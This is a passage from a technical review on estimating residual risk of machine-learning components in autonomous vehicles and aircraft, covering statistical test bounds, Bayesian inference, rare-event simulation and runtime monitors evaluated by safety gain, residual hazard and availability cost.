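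A rule against driving in construction zones would exclude the dangerous condition and leave most of the service running, but the car has to recognise a zone to obey the rule, and recognition was one of the things that had failed. A rule against all freeways needs only a map. It removes almost all of this risk but also excludes a large amount of safe driving. An intermediate rule would use a map of the closures that road authorities plan in advance, but it would not cover a lane that police close after a crash.

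The dates also affect how to estimate p_s. Five of the Phoenix events happened on one day, and all seven of the Bay Area events happened on another. Errors shared across a fleet cluster like this, so treating each drive through a construction zone as an independent trial would make a day with seven failures seem far less likely than it is.

### Operating limits for general-purpose AI

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposes operational design domains for all AI systems, including models that can perform almost any text or image task. Instead of roads and weather, these domains describe the application, the people involved, the part of the system through which harm could arise, protected characteristics such as race or disability, and the assets at stake. Assessors list the hazards in each combination, such as a skin cancer classifier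 missing tumours on darker skin because its training data contained too few examples. Khlaaf argues that without such limits, a general model has too many possible uses for its risk to be assessed. She therefore calls for a separate assessment of each intended use, much as aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design rather than flying vehicles in general. Holding a system to its stated uses is difficult, however. A robotaxi operator can keep its cars off a road, but a person who types a medical question into a writing assistant moves it into another domain, possibly without anyone noticing. The developer would also need exposures for uses that people are still inventing, and Khlaaf leaves the estimation of likelihoods to future work. For an open-ended model, the framework can help assessors search for hazards systematically, but it does not yet supply either factor of the risk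 formula.

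## Estimating residual risk from tests and simulation

Limiting a system's operating conditions removes some of the harm it can do, and developers then have to estimate the residual risk. Before release, most of the evidence comes from tests, and tests of a well-built system usually produce no failures. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of trials.

### Trials without a failure

Suppose a component fails with probability p in each trial, independently of the other trials. It then gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If that probability is 5 percent or less, a component this bad would rarely have passed. A tester who has seen n clean trials can therefore claim, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure probability is below p. Solving for n gives

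```
(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p
```

because ln(0.05) is close to −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

The taxiing sign detector is allowed to miss at most 2 signs in 10,000. To show this with 95 percent confidence, testers need 14,978 approaches to signs without a miss. One miss raises the requirement to about 23,700 approaches, and two misses raise it to about 31,500.

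Many good detectors would fail this test. A detector that misses 1 sign in 10,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 14,978 approaches without a miss. To have a 90 percent chance of passing, a detector must miss no more than about 1 sign in 142,000, or 1/28 of the permitted rate.

The approaches also have to be independent. Driving up to the same 50 signs 300 times each would mostly repeat the same 50 trials and would provide no evidence about a faded sign at another airport.

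### The RAND mileage estimate

Because road deaths are rare, the same arithmetic gives very long test distances. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and three divided by that rate is 275 million miles. The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, published this figure in 2016 as the distance autonomous cars would have to drive without a death to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use the RAND study as their benchmark. They also cite its estimate that showing autonomous cars to be 20 percent safer than human drivers would take about 5 billion miles, during which about 43 people would die.

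Waymo had driven a little over 20 million autonomous miles when Zhao and colleagues wrote, so 275 million seemed out of reach. The 4,488 driverless cars that Waymo recalled in November 2026 would cover that distance in about 13 months if each drove 150 miles a day. But a fleet of that size exists only after release, when the cars already endanger other people, so its mileage can confirm the decision to release them but comes too late to justify it. The fleet's software also changes as the miles accumulate.

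### Hoeffding's inequality

Counting clean trials does not work for the sign detector's individual images, because the network may miss up to one in ten. Testers instead measure an error rate and need to know how far it could be from the true one. Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit that holds whatever the distribution of the data:

```
P(|true rate − measured rate| > t) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nt²)

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2t²)
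```

Here n is the number of independent samples, t is the tolerance, and δ is the accepted chance that the gap exceeds the tolerance.

Pai sets δ at 0.001 and the tolerance at 0.012, which is half the gap between the required miss rate of 0.1 and the highest rate that would meet the safety objective, 0.124. The formula then gives 26,393 independent samples. If the network's miss rate on those samples is 0.1, its true miss rate is almost certainly below 0.112.

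This sample size is pessimistic, as Pai points out, because the inequality has to hold for every possible distribution. Because the miss rate is near 0.1, a normal approximation needs only about 6,800 images for the same tolerance and confidence.

Independence is the harder condition to meet. If misses among the twelve images of an approach have a correlation of 0.5, then 26,393 images from 2,200 approaches provide only as much evidence as about 4,100 independent images. Testers could avoid this by using a single image from each approach, but they would then need 26,393 approaches, more than the 14,978 needed to test the objective for whole signs directly.

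Hoeffding's inequality also requires a very large sample when the probability p is small, because the tolerance can be no larger than p and the sample size grows with the inverse square of the tolerance. Even the one-sided form requires 1/(2p) times as many samples as failure-free testing at the same confidence. For 2 missed signs in 10,000, that is 2,500 times as many, or about 37 million approaches.

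### A certificate for one failure in a billion

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose using this inequality to certify AI systems under laws such as the EU AI Act, which requires evidence that high-risk systems are safe but sets no acceptable failure rate. In their scheme, a public authority first fixes a failure probability and the range of disturbances that the system must withstand. The developer then runs a test that needs no access to the network's internals:

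1. Draw images that the network classifies correctly, such as images in which it finds a pedestrian.
2. Disturb each image at random many times, for example with simulated glare or a scratched lens, and record the network's confidence in its strongest wrong answer.
3. Fit a normal distribution to these confidences, after a transformation if necessary, and calculate the probability that a wrong answer crosses the failure threshold.
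4. Average the results over all the images and add a margin from Hoeffding's inequality. The system passes if the total does not exceed the authority's limit.

Levy and Perl's worked example is an automatic emergency brake with a limit of 10⁻⁹ per operating hour and a confidence of 99 percent, but they report no measurements for it. They write that the inequality lets a developer calculate the sample size in advance, but they do not give the result, which is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. A million processors, each checking 1,000 images a second, would need 73 years to test that many. Failure-free testing would take about 4.6 billion trials, which one such processor could run in 53 days. Somebody would still have to supply that many independent, realistic images, and the network would have to get every one right.

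Levy and Perl acknowledge that the bound is conservative and could lead developers to abandon systems that are safe enough. At this limit, even a perfect network would fail, because with a billion images the margin alone is 4.8 × 10⁻⁵, which is 48,000 times the limit.

More samples would not fix the other problems. The test starts from images that the network gets right, so it does not count pedestrians the network never detects. A probability of 10⁻⁹ lies six standard deviations out on the normal curve, where no practical sample can show whether the curve fits. In a comparison with exact counts for text containing typing errors, the method was off by at most 0.17 percentage points. That error is small for an estimate near 94 percent, but it is 1.7 million times the limit for the brake. The limit is also a rate per hour, while the test measures a probability per disturbed image, and the paper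 does not convert one into the other.

An authority should fix the limit publicly before anyone runs the test, as the proposal requires. But the proposed test cannot verify a limit of one in a billion.

### Starting from a prior belief

Bayesian methods let a developer combine road test results with earlier evidence from design reviews, simulation and backup systems. The developer uses the earlier evidence to state a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and then updates it with the test results. When the tests produce no failures, however, the estimated failure rate depends heavily on the prior, and a complete prior is hard to justify for a car that has barely been on the road.

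Conservative Bayesian inference works from a much weaker statement. In the version by Zhao and colleagues, the assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is at or below some engineering goal g. Many priors fit this statement, and the method uses whichever one gives the lowest final confidence. If the tests produce no failures, the worst prior puts θ on the goal itself and the rest just above the claimed limit p. The confidence c after n clean miles, and the number of miles needed to reach it, are then

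```
c = θ(1 − g)ⁿ / [ θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ ]

n ≈ [ ln(c / (1 − c)) − ln(θ / (1 − θ)) ] / (p − g)
```

Zhao and colleagues apply this to the RAND target, with an engineering goal 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who is 90 percent confident that the car meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's figure. One who is only 10 percent confident needs 476 million. The table adds two more cases from the same formula, and the last column shows how easily a car no safer than a human driver would pass:

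| Prior confidence in the goal | Miles needed without a death | Chance that a car as dangerous as a human driver gets that far |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 0.6% |
| 50% | 273 million | 5% |
| 90% | 69 million | 47% |
| 95% | 0 | 100% |

Almost all of the saving comes from the prior. A prior confidence of 90 percent means odds of 9 to 1, and the target of 95 percent means odds of 19 to 1, so the driving only has to roughly double the odds. Reviewers should therefore examine the basis for the 90 percent most closely. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means and on the record of similar systems, but a learned component by itself rarely has such a record.

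A single death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion under the same theorem. After a death, the worst prior puts the favourable 90 percent of the probability on the lowest failure rate that the assessor considers possible, 10⁻¹⁵ per mile in the published example, because a death is least likely at that rate.

Other work extends the method to more realistic conditions. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) adds an unknown probability that one failure directly follows another, so the tests no longer have to be independent. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a staged release in which the operator starts with little exposure and each period of safe driving supports a prediction for a limited period ahead.

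### Small cells around known examples

Testers can also learn more from each labelled image by checking what happens close to it. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, estimate the probability λ that a network misclassifies its next input. Their formula has the same form as the sum over situations, but the cells are far smaller:

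```
λ = Σ Op_i · λ_i
```

Op_i is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λ_i is the share of inputs in that cell that the network gets wrong. The cell size is set below the smallest measured distance between two examples with different labels, so that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label. The method estimates Op_i by smoothing recorded data and λ_i by drawing random inputs within the cell. It then adds up the products of Op_i and λ_i over all cells and combines the uncertainties.

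Dong and colleagues first tried the method on an artificial problem, classifying points in a square, which they divided into 62,500 cells. The estimated probability of misclassification was 0.49 percent, although the network misclassified 1.8 percent of the test points. If the test points are typical of use, both figures estimate the same quantity and should roughly agree. They take the difference as a sign that the network is robust to small changes in its input.

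The method's labelling rule may also explain part of the gap. A cell with no labelled example gets its label from a majority vote of the network's own answers. If the network is wrong throughout such a cell, the method counts all its answers there as correct. Dong and colleagues assume that the network beats random guessing in every cell. They concede that this is a strong assumption if the network performs very badly in some regions, and finding those regions is the most important part of estimating safety.

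The stated precision is doubtful too. The reported upper bound, at 97.5 percent confidence, is 0.004899, less than 0.2 percent above the estimate. The published formula gives this bound only if the figures listed as variances are actually standard deviations. If they are variances, the bound is about 0.009.

Images have too many dimensions for a complete grid, so Dong and colleagues use a second network to compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers, estimate the probabilities in that smaller space, and test a random sample of its cells. They applied this version to detectors on a simulated underwater vehicle and on a real ground robot that reads five kinds of traffic sign. Training the robot's detector to resist small disturbances lowered its mean average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and the reliability estimates suggested that this loss could outweigh the gain in robustness.

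### Simulating rare events

Simulation avoids the danger of road tests, but a simulator that reproduces ordinary traffic spends most of its time on uneventful driving. *Importance sampling* changes the mix. The tester simulates dangerous encounters more often than they really occur, then gives each crash a weight that corrects for this:

```
P(crash) ≈ (1/n) · Σ 1_crash(x) · p(x) / q(x)
```

The sum runs over n simulated encounters. The indicator 1_crash(x) is 1 if encounter x ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the probability of encounter x in real traffic, and q(x) is its probability in the simulation.

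Suppose one encounter in 10,000 is a very close cut-in, and the car crashes in 1 percent of these. Ordinary simulation would need about 100 million encounters to produce 100 crashes. If half of the simulated encounters are close cut-ins, 20,000 encounters are enough, or 1/5,000 as many. Each crash then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, and the estimated crash rate is 100 × 0.0002/20,000, or one crash per million encounters.

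*Splitting* estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. The tester defines a series of levels, such as ever smaller gaps between two cars, so that about a tenth of the runs that reach one level also reach the next. At each level, the simulation restarts from the runs that got that far. An event with a probability of one in a million takes six levels, and the estimate is the product of the fractions of runs that reach each level. With 1,000 runs per level, this takes about 6,000 runs, whereas ordinary simulation would need millions to produce the event. Dong and colleagues used an adaptive form of splitting to search for misclassifications within their cells. It took 6.74 seconds per cell on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, so 1,000 cells would take less than two hours.

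These methods can miss crashes that happen where the tester did not expect them. Suppose the car in the example also crashes in 1 of every 100,000 ordinary encounters, for a reason nobody suspected. The 10,000 ordinary encounters the tester simulated have a 90 percent chance of including none of these unsuspected crashes. In that case, the tester would report one crash per million encounters, with a margin of about 20 percent either way, when the true rate is about 11 per million.

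The weights are another source of error, since they come from traffic data. If close cut-ins are five times as common on the road as in the data, the crashes they cause are also five times as common as estimated. The simulator must also produce sensor data that cause the network to make errors about as often as real data do. Dong and colleagues defend using simulation if developers can justify its fidelity, cover enough scenarios and validate it with at least some real tests.

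### Failures nobody has listed

Some failures are missing from both the tests and the hazard analysis. Salay and colleagues reserved part of their crash budget for them. One way to judge how large such a reserve should be is to look at how often testing still reveals new kinds of failure. The Good–Turing estimate, which grew out of wartime codebreaking by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, uses the kinds that have occurred exactly once:

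```
rate of new kinds ≈ N₁ / T
```

N₁ is the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once, and T is the total test time. If many kinds have appeared only once, there are probably many others that have not appeared yet.

Suppose 10,000 hours of driving have revealed 40 kinds of failure, six of them only once. A new kind should appear about once in the next 1,700 hours. If every kind had appeared at least twice, the estimated rate of new kinds would be zero, which is too optimistic. In that case, testers can use the same rule as for clean trials: after a further 10,000 hours without a new kind, the rate of new kinds is below 3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour with 95 percent confidence.

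That is still far from a target such as 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour. A system could have 1,000 unknown kinds of failure, each occurring once in 100 million hours. Together they would cause one failure every 100,000 hours, and 10,000 hours of testing would have a 90 percent chance of revealing none of them. The estimate is therefore much more useful for showing that testing is incomplete than for showing that it is complete.

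The result also depends on how testers define a kind of failure. If they file a missed wheelchair user and a missed cyclist together under "missed road user", the second is not counted as new and the estimate falls. The count does not measure severity and omits unnoticed failures. It also applies only to the conditions tested. For example, driving in dry weather would not have revealed that Waymo's cars could detect deep water and still drive into it.

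### When the software or the city changes

A test result applies to one version of a system in one mix of conditions. Retraining can change any of a network's responses, so strictly the count of failure-free trials restarts at zero after every update. The sign detector would then need another 14,978 approaches. Replaying recorded approaches takes much less effort, but if developers adjust each new version until it passes, the recordings become training data and no longer provide an independent test.

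A move to a foggier city can also invalidate an estimate, even if the software stays the same. But discarding all the old evidence seems wasteful when there is good reason to think the new conditions are no harder. Zhao and colleagues let the assessor state how confident they are that the new city or software version is no worse than the old one. After 69 million clean miles in the old city, an assessor who is certain of this needs no further driving. At 99 percent confidence, the new city requires about 19 million clean miles, and at 80 percent it requires about 170 million, more than twice what the old city needed. Beyond a certain point, more clean miles in the old city increase the number required in the new one, because they make it more likely that the old city was unusually easy.

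Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a hypothetical car that moves from winter to summer driving. Adverse scenarios make up 14 percent of driving in winter and 9 percent in summer, so they assume 90 percent confidence that summer is no worse. They also assume 80 percent confidence, for each season, that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios. They want to show that it fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, adding 1,000 failure-free winter ones raises confidence in that claim from 0.844 to 0.899. By their calculation, the winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, and further winter evidence adds little.

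The two confidence figures look too high. They are meant to be lower bounds, but one prior that meets all the stated conditions gives 0.827 without the winter scenarios and 0.847 with them. This prior assigns 10% probability to a car that never fails in winter but slightly exceeds the limit in summer. Under it, the 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 160 summer ones, a ratio of the same order as the published one. Old evidence is therefore still useful in a new setting, but each old scenario counts for much less than a new one. The example also assumes that the software stays the same. For a retrained network, tests would also have to support the belief that the new version is no worse.

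### Recording a bound or an abstention

Some published residual risk figures cannot be compared with a safety target. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) calculates one for a warehouse robot under attack. It multiplies scores for the frequency, reach, feasibility, severity and spread of the attack, then divides by the effectiveness of the robot's controls. In their model, the controls reduce the chance of a catastrophe within 0.75 seconds from 77 to 51 percent, and the risk score is 2,563,283. The score has no unit, and Karim and colleagues advise using it only for comparisons.

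When there are too few data to estimate a risk, readers can easily mistake a blank in a safety report for a risk of zero. To prevent this, *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, requires residual risk to be recorded as either an upper bound or an explicit abstention. A claim about a failure rate counts as supported only if its upper confidence bound is no higher than a threshold the assessors fixed before the test. If the bound is higher, the claim is unresolved, and the developer may not treat it as safe.

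The worked example is a customer service agent that can issue refunds. A limited pilot requires that at most 10 percent of forced attempts at an excessive refund succeed. In the first test, none of 25 attempts succeeds, but the upper confidence bound on the success rate is 13.7 percent, so the claim is unresolved. After engineers add an independent check on refunds, none of 60 attempts succeeds, the bound falls to 6.0 percent, and the claim is supported for the pilot. There are no data on harm that the refund policy might cause when the agent works as intended, so the record contains an abstention for that harm.

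The 6 percent applies to each forced attempt. To calculate the expected loss, the developer would also need to know how often such attempts occur and how much loss each successful one causes.

Srivastava also rules out multiplying the failure probabilities of two safeguards without evidence that they fail independently, a common shortcut to a low risk estimate. If one safeguard fails in 10 percent of cases and the other in 20 percent, multiplying gives a 2 percent chance that both fail. But if they tend to fail in the same cases, both could fail in as many as 10 percent.

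The larger a change to the system, the more it weakens existing evidence. Each piece of evidence comes with a list of the components it depends on. If it depends critically on the model, a patch to the model requires a review, a minor update requires a new test, and a major update invalidates the evidence. The rules do not yet cover a series of small patches that add up to a large change.

R-BED's statistical bounds are standard, but there is little evidence that the framework as a whole works. Srivastava invented the refund agent and all of its test results, and the accompanying script only checks the arithmetic. The paper lists seven untested hypotheses about whether the framework works in practice, including whether reviewers would agree on the status of a claim and whether teams could keep the records at an acceptable cost.

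## Runtime monitors and what they add to safety

A *runtime monitor* checks during operation whether a component's input or output is trustworthy and triggers a response if it is not. One of its tasks is to detect conditions the vehicle is meant to avoid, since a rule against driving in fog, for example, helps only if the vehicle can detect fog. Before lowering a risk estimate because of a monitor, a developer needs to know how many errors it catches, how many correct outputs it rejects, and what the vehicle can safely do after an alarm.

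### Conditions, inputs and model behaviour

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort monitors into three kinds according to what they check.

A *domain monitor* checks whether the vehicle is inside its operational design domain. It compares measurements such as position, speed and rainfall with written limits, and raises an alarm when one crosses its limit. The rules are ordinary code, so engineers can verify them with standard methods. The monitor cannot detect a condition for which it has no sensor or no rule. A learned component can also fail while every measurement is within its limit, as when a detector misses a pedestrian on a clear day.

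An *input monitor* checks for out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs that differ from the component's training data. A simple version measures each image's brightness and rejects images that are darker or brighter than nearly all the training images. A more elaborate version uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and rebuild them. It rebuilds familiar images well, so a large rebuilding error indicates an unfamiliar one. According to the survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024), simple image statistics are good at detecting sensor defects and changes in light or weather but tend to miss new kinds of object. A horse on the road, for example, hardly changes an image's brightness. Neither version uses the component's output, so neither can detect a mistake on an image that looks familiar.

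A *model monitor* checks a learned component using values the component computes, such as the activations of its inner layers, its confidence or its final output. One rule rejects outputs with low confidence. Another runs the network several times with random parts switched off and rejects the output if the results vary too much. A third flags an object that keeps appearing and disappearing from frame to frame. All of these can fail when the network is confidently and consistently wrong. Many rules also examine only the boxes a detector reports, so they do not catch objects the detector misses.

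*Mechanistic interpretability*, the study of what a network's inner parts compute, has led to a new check of this kind. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) first establishes which internal features a landing network relies on for its estimate. The monitor then discards any estimate made while those features are absent, even if the image looks normal and the network's confidence is high. But as Sharifi (2024) points out in *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, a company that buys a perception component often has no access to its training data or internals. Such a company may be able to monitor only inputs, outputs and operating conditions.

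The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends monitoring several of these at once, along with data flow and the model's response time. It also recommends that monitors detect gradual shifts in the data as a whole. No single image reveals such a shift, so this task is closer to tracking indicators across a fleet.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

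Much of the research on monitors measures how well they separate familiar from unfamiliar images. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that this is the wrong test because a monitor's purpose is to catch errors. They call an input *out of model scope* if the monitored network gets it wrong. Unlike being out of distribution, which depends only on the task and the training data, being out of model scope also depends on the network, so a retrained network may need a different monitor.

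A network often generalises to images unlike those it was trained on, and a monitor that rejects these images discards correct outputs without any benefit. The network also makes mistakes on images just like its training data, which a monitor that checks only for unfamiliar images will miss.

In one illustration, an image classifier was right on 93.7 percent of ordinary test photographs, 80.4 percent after the researchers doubled the brightness, and 37.9 percent at four times the brightness. Suppose a monitor rejected every brightened photograph and no ordinary ones. Given 1,000 ordinary photographs and 1,000 at double brightness, it would remove 196 errors, reject 804 correct answers and miss the 63 errors on ordinary photographs. At four times the brightness, it would remove 621 errors, reject 379 correct answers and miss the same 63 errors. The monitor would score perfectly at detecting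 unfamiliar images in both cases, but it would be far more useful in the second.

There is also no obvious point at which brightening a photograph makes it unfamiliar. Guérin and colleagues cite work showing that even ordinary test images usually lie outside the range spanned by the training images, so any definition of unfamiliarity requires choosing a boundary. Counting errors avoids that choice, since testers can run the network and compare its outputs with the correct labels.

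Tests of six monitoring methods on 54 combinations of network and unfamiliar data showed that very good scores for detecting unfamiliar images could give a false impression of safety and did not identify the monitor that was best at catching errors. The experiments also support leaving out the training images that the network misclassifies when fitting a monitor, because otherwise the monitor learns to accept the patterns that accompany mistakes.

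Detecting unfamiliar inputs is still useful, because testers can count errors only on the data they have, and a monitor will run in conditions that nobody tested. In those conditions, a warning that the input is unlike anything in the training data may be the only warning available.

### What happens after an alarm

The mildest response is to reject the output and look for a better one. Ferreira and colleagues list several ways to do this, including switching to a backup sensor, removing haze from the image, or examining part of the scene again at higher resolution. If the network cannot distinguish a car from a truck, the system may be able to continue with the label "vehicle".

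A second response is to switch to a simpler controller that engineers have verified. In the *neural simplex architecture*, the learned controller drives while its behaviour is safe, and the simpler one takes over when it is not. This is much harder for perception, because a verified braking routine still needs the pedestrian's location, and in many systems only the learned component can provide it.

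The remaining options are to hand control to a person or to stop. Both take time, and the time available depends on speed. If d is the distance to a possible obstacle, v the speed and a the braking rate, then

```
time available = (d − v² / 2a) / v
```

In fog with 100 metres of visibility, a car travelling at 100 km/h and braking at 6 m/s² needs 64 metres to stop. That leaves 1.3 seconds for the monitor to raise an alarm and for the driver or the system to apply the brakes. A driver who needs three seconds to take over could stop in time only if the car were travelling at about 75 km/h or less.

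Monitors can allow more time to respond by predicting safety violations before they happen. Sharifi trained networks to forecast safety measures, such as an aircraft's distance from the taxiway centreline, from recent behaviour and operating conditions. In simulated taxiing and driving, a forecasting network called the Temporal Fusion Transformer predicted imminent violations best, and its computing demands were acceptable. This kind of monitor can forecast safety without checking whether each output is correct, so it need not flag harmless errors, such as mistaking an animal on the road for a pedestrian and stopping for it.

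Stopping is not always safe either, though many evaluations of monitors assume that a stationary car is in a safe state. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of emergency braking on a highway. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports two fatal US crashes in which Teslas with driver assistance engaged were stationary in live traffic lanes. Tesla redacted the reasons for the stops, so the public record does not show whether a monitor played any part.

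### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define three measures of a monitor. The *safety gain* (SG) is the hazard it removes, the *residual hazard* (RH) is the hazard it leaves, and the *availability cost* (AC) is the useful operation it gives up. On a test set of n inputs, they are

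```
SG = (1/n) · Σ [ S(f,m) − S(f) ]
RH = (1/n) · Σ [ S(f*) − S(f,m) ]
AC = (1/n) · Σ [ M(f) − M(f,m) ]
```

Here f is the component alone, (f,m) is the component with its monitor, and f* is a perfect component. S is the safety return, a score for how safe the events following a prediction are. M is the mission return, a similar score for progress with the task. The full definitions average over the operational design domain, weighted by how likely each input is. Nobody can calculate that average, so testers use a labelled test set and have to justify treating it as representative of real operation.

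Adding the first two lines gives

```
SG + RH = (1/n) · Σ [ S(f*) − S(f) ]
```

S(f,m) cancels because it occurs once with each sign, leaving the hazard of the component without a monitor. A monitor therefore divides a fixed amount of hazard between SG and RH. Two monitors tested with the same component on the same data must have the same total, which is a useful check on published results.

In the simplest scoring, S is 0 if a wrong output gets through and 1 otherwise, and M is 0 if the monitor rejects a correct output and 1 otherwise. Suppose testers run a detector and its monitor on 1,000 images, with these results:

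| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector right | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Detector wrong | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The same counts give several different percentages, depending on the denominator:

| Measure | Calculation | Value | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety gain | 60 / 1,000 | 0.060 | All images |
| Residual hazard | 40 / 1,000 | 0.040 | All images |
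| Availability cost | 90 / 1,000 | 0.090 | All images |
| Share of errors caught | 60 / 100 | 0.60 | Wrong outputs |
| False alarm rate | 90 / 900 | 0.10 | Correct outputs |
| Share of alarms that are justified | 60 / 150 | 0.40 | Rejected images |
| Error rate after monitoring | 40 / 850 | 0.047 | Accepted images |

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to 0.100, the detector's error rate without the monitor. A supplier could truthfully advertise that the monitor catches 60 percent of errors with a false alarm rate of 10 percent. Most of its alarms are nevertheless false, because correct outputs are nine times as common as wrong ones.

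A monitor that rejected 150 images at random would also have a safety gain of about 0.015, because it would catch about 15 of the 100 errors. But the error rate among the accepted images would still be 10 percent. A monitor's share of justified alarms has to be higher than the component's overall error rate to show that the monitor can distinguish good outputs from bad ones.

Some published monitors barely pass this test. Guerin and colleagues tried two on a small photograph classifier, using images with altered brightness. The monitor based on the classifier's own features had a safety gain of 0.074, a residual hazard of 0.251 and an availability cost of 0.154. It therefore rejected 22.8 percent of the images, and the classifier was wrong on 32.5 percent of those. The classifier was also wrong on 32.5 percent of all the images, so random rejection would have done equally well. The other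 monitor, which used an autoencoder, did slightly better: the classifier was wrong on 38 percent of the images it rejected.

### Three monitors for runway detection

Dario and colleagues tested all three kinds of monitor together on a network that finds the runway in images taken during a landing. Their training data came from LARD, a public dataset with 12,212 synthetic training images made with Google Earth Studio.

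The operational design domain required clear daylight, a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and an aircraft inside a cone-shaped approach path. The cone extended from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles before the runway, up to 4 degrees to either side, with limits on the aircraft's descent angle and attitude. Of the training images, 7,868, or 64 percent, were inside the cone. The researchers discarded the others and split these by runway, because images of the same runway are too similar to use for both training and validation. This gave them 6,410 images of 22 runways for training and 1,458 of five others for validation. They used these sets to tune YOLOv5-n, a small, fast object detector.

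The monitors worked in series:

1. The domain monitor compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the limits of the cone. It did not check the weather, because LARD contains no weather data.
2. The input monitor measured four properties of each image: brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and the amount of edges. It rejected an image if any property fell in the extreme tails of its distribution in the training images, with a cut-off such as 1 percent.
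3. The model monitor ran after the detector. It used the raw scores in the detector's last layer and compared them with the ranges of scores that had accompanied correct detections in training. Scores outside all the ranges led to a rejection.

The first test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. The detector was wrong on 20.2 percent of the images, meaning that it missed the runway or reported a false one. A reported box had to overlap the true one by at least 70 percent to count as correct. The first three columns of figures give the published results as shares of all 2,212 images, and the last two are calculated from them.

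| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among rejected images | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | | 20.2% |
| Domain | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22% | 19.6% |
| Input | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 21% | 19.9% |
| Model | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 38% | 18.1% |
| Domain and input | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 21% | 19.5% |
| Domain and model | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27% | 17.6% |
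| Input and model | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 26% | 18.0% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 24% | 17.7% |

(The 20.2 percent does not quite fit the detector's reported recall of 0.781. Each image contains exactly one runway, so that recall implies misses on 21.9 percent of the images, even before counting false runways.)

Together the monitors removed 48 percent of the errors. Dario and colleagues take the nearly additive gains as evidence that the three kinds of monitor complement each other. The combined gain of 0.097 is about three quarters of the sum of the individual gains, which suggests that the monitors mostly caught different errors.

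But most of that gain came from the three monitors rejecting 41 percent of the images. They lowered the residual hazard from 0.202 to 0.105, while rejecting the same share at random would have lowered it to about 0.120. The detector was still wrong on 17.7 percent of the images they accepted. Adding the input monitor to the other two increased the loss of availability by half and did not improve that error rate.

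The domain monitor did little better than chance because the detector was almost as accurate outside the approach cone as inside it. A breach of the operating limits was therefore a poor sign of an error for this detector. The cone still has a purpose, since a developer may have evidence of safety only for images within it. Only the model monitor's alarms were clearly more informative than chance.

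Reduced availability can itself create a hazard, because for a function that gives warnings, rejecting an output can be as dangerous as getting it wrong. The three monitors rejected 39 percent of the detector's correct outputs (0.311 out of 0.798). Suppose monitors with that false alarm rate were attached to the taxiing sign detector, which has to find a sign in six of twelve images. With a recall of 0.9, only about 55 percent of the images would then yield an accepted detection. By the binomial formula, the system would miss about one sign in four, compared with one in 20,000 without the monitors.

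### Fog, blur and noise

For the second test, Dario and colleagues made corrupted copies of the 2,212 images, using five kinds of corruption at three levels of severity. Aircraft position and attitude stayed the same, so the domain monitor could not notice the change. These are some of the results, with the clean images for comparison:

| Images | Hazard without monitor | Input monitor: gain | Input monitor: cost | Model monitor: gain | Model monitor: cost |
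|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.202 | 0.041 | 0.150 | 0.040 | 0.066 |
| Fog, mild | 0.242 | 0.089 | 0.311 | 0.050 | 0.076 |
| Fog, severe | 0.293 | 0.281 | 0.666 | 0.080 | 0.090 |
| Frosted blur, medium | 0.386 | 0.060 | 0.134 | 0.062 | 0.108 |
| Noise, mild | 0.319 | 0.319 | 0.679 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Noise, severe | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.184 | 0.047 | 0.085 |

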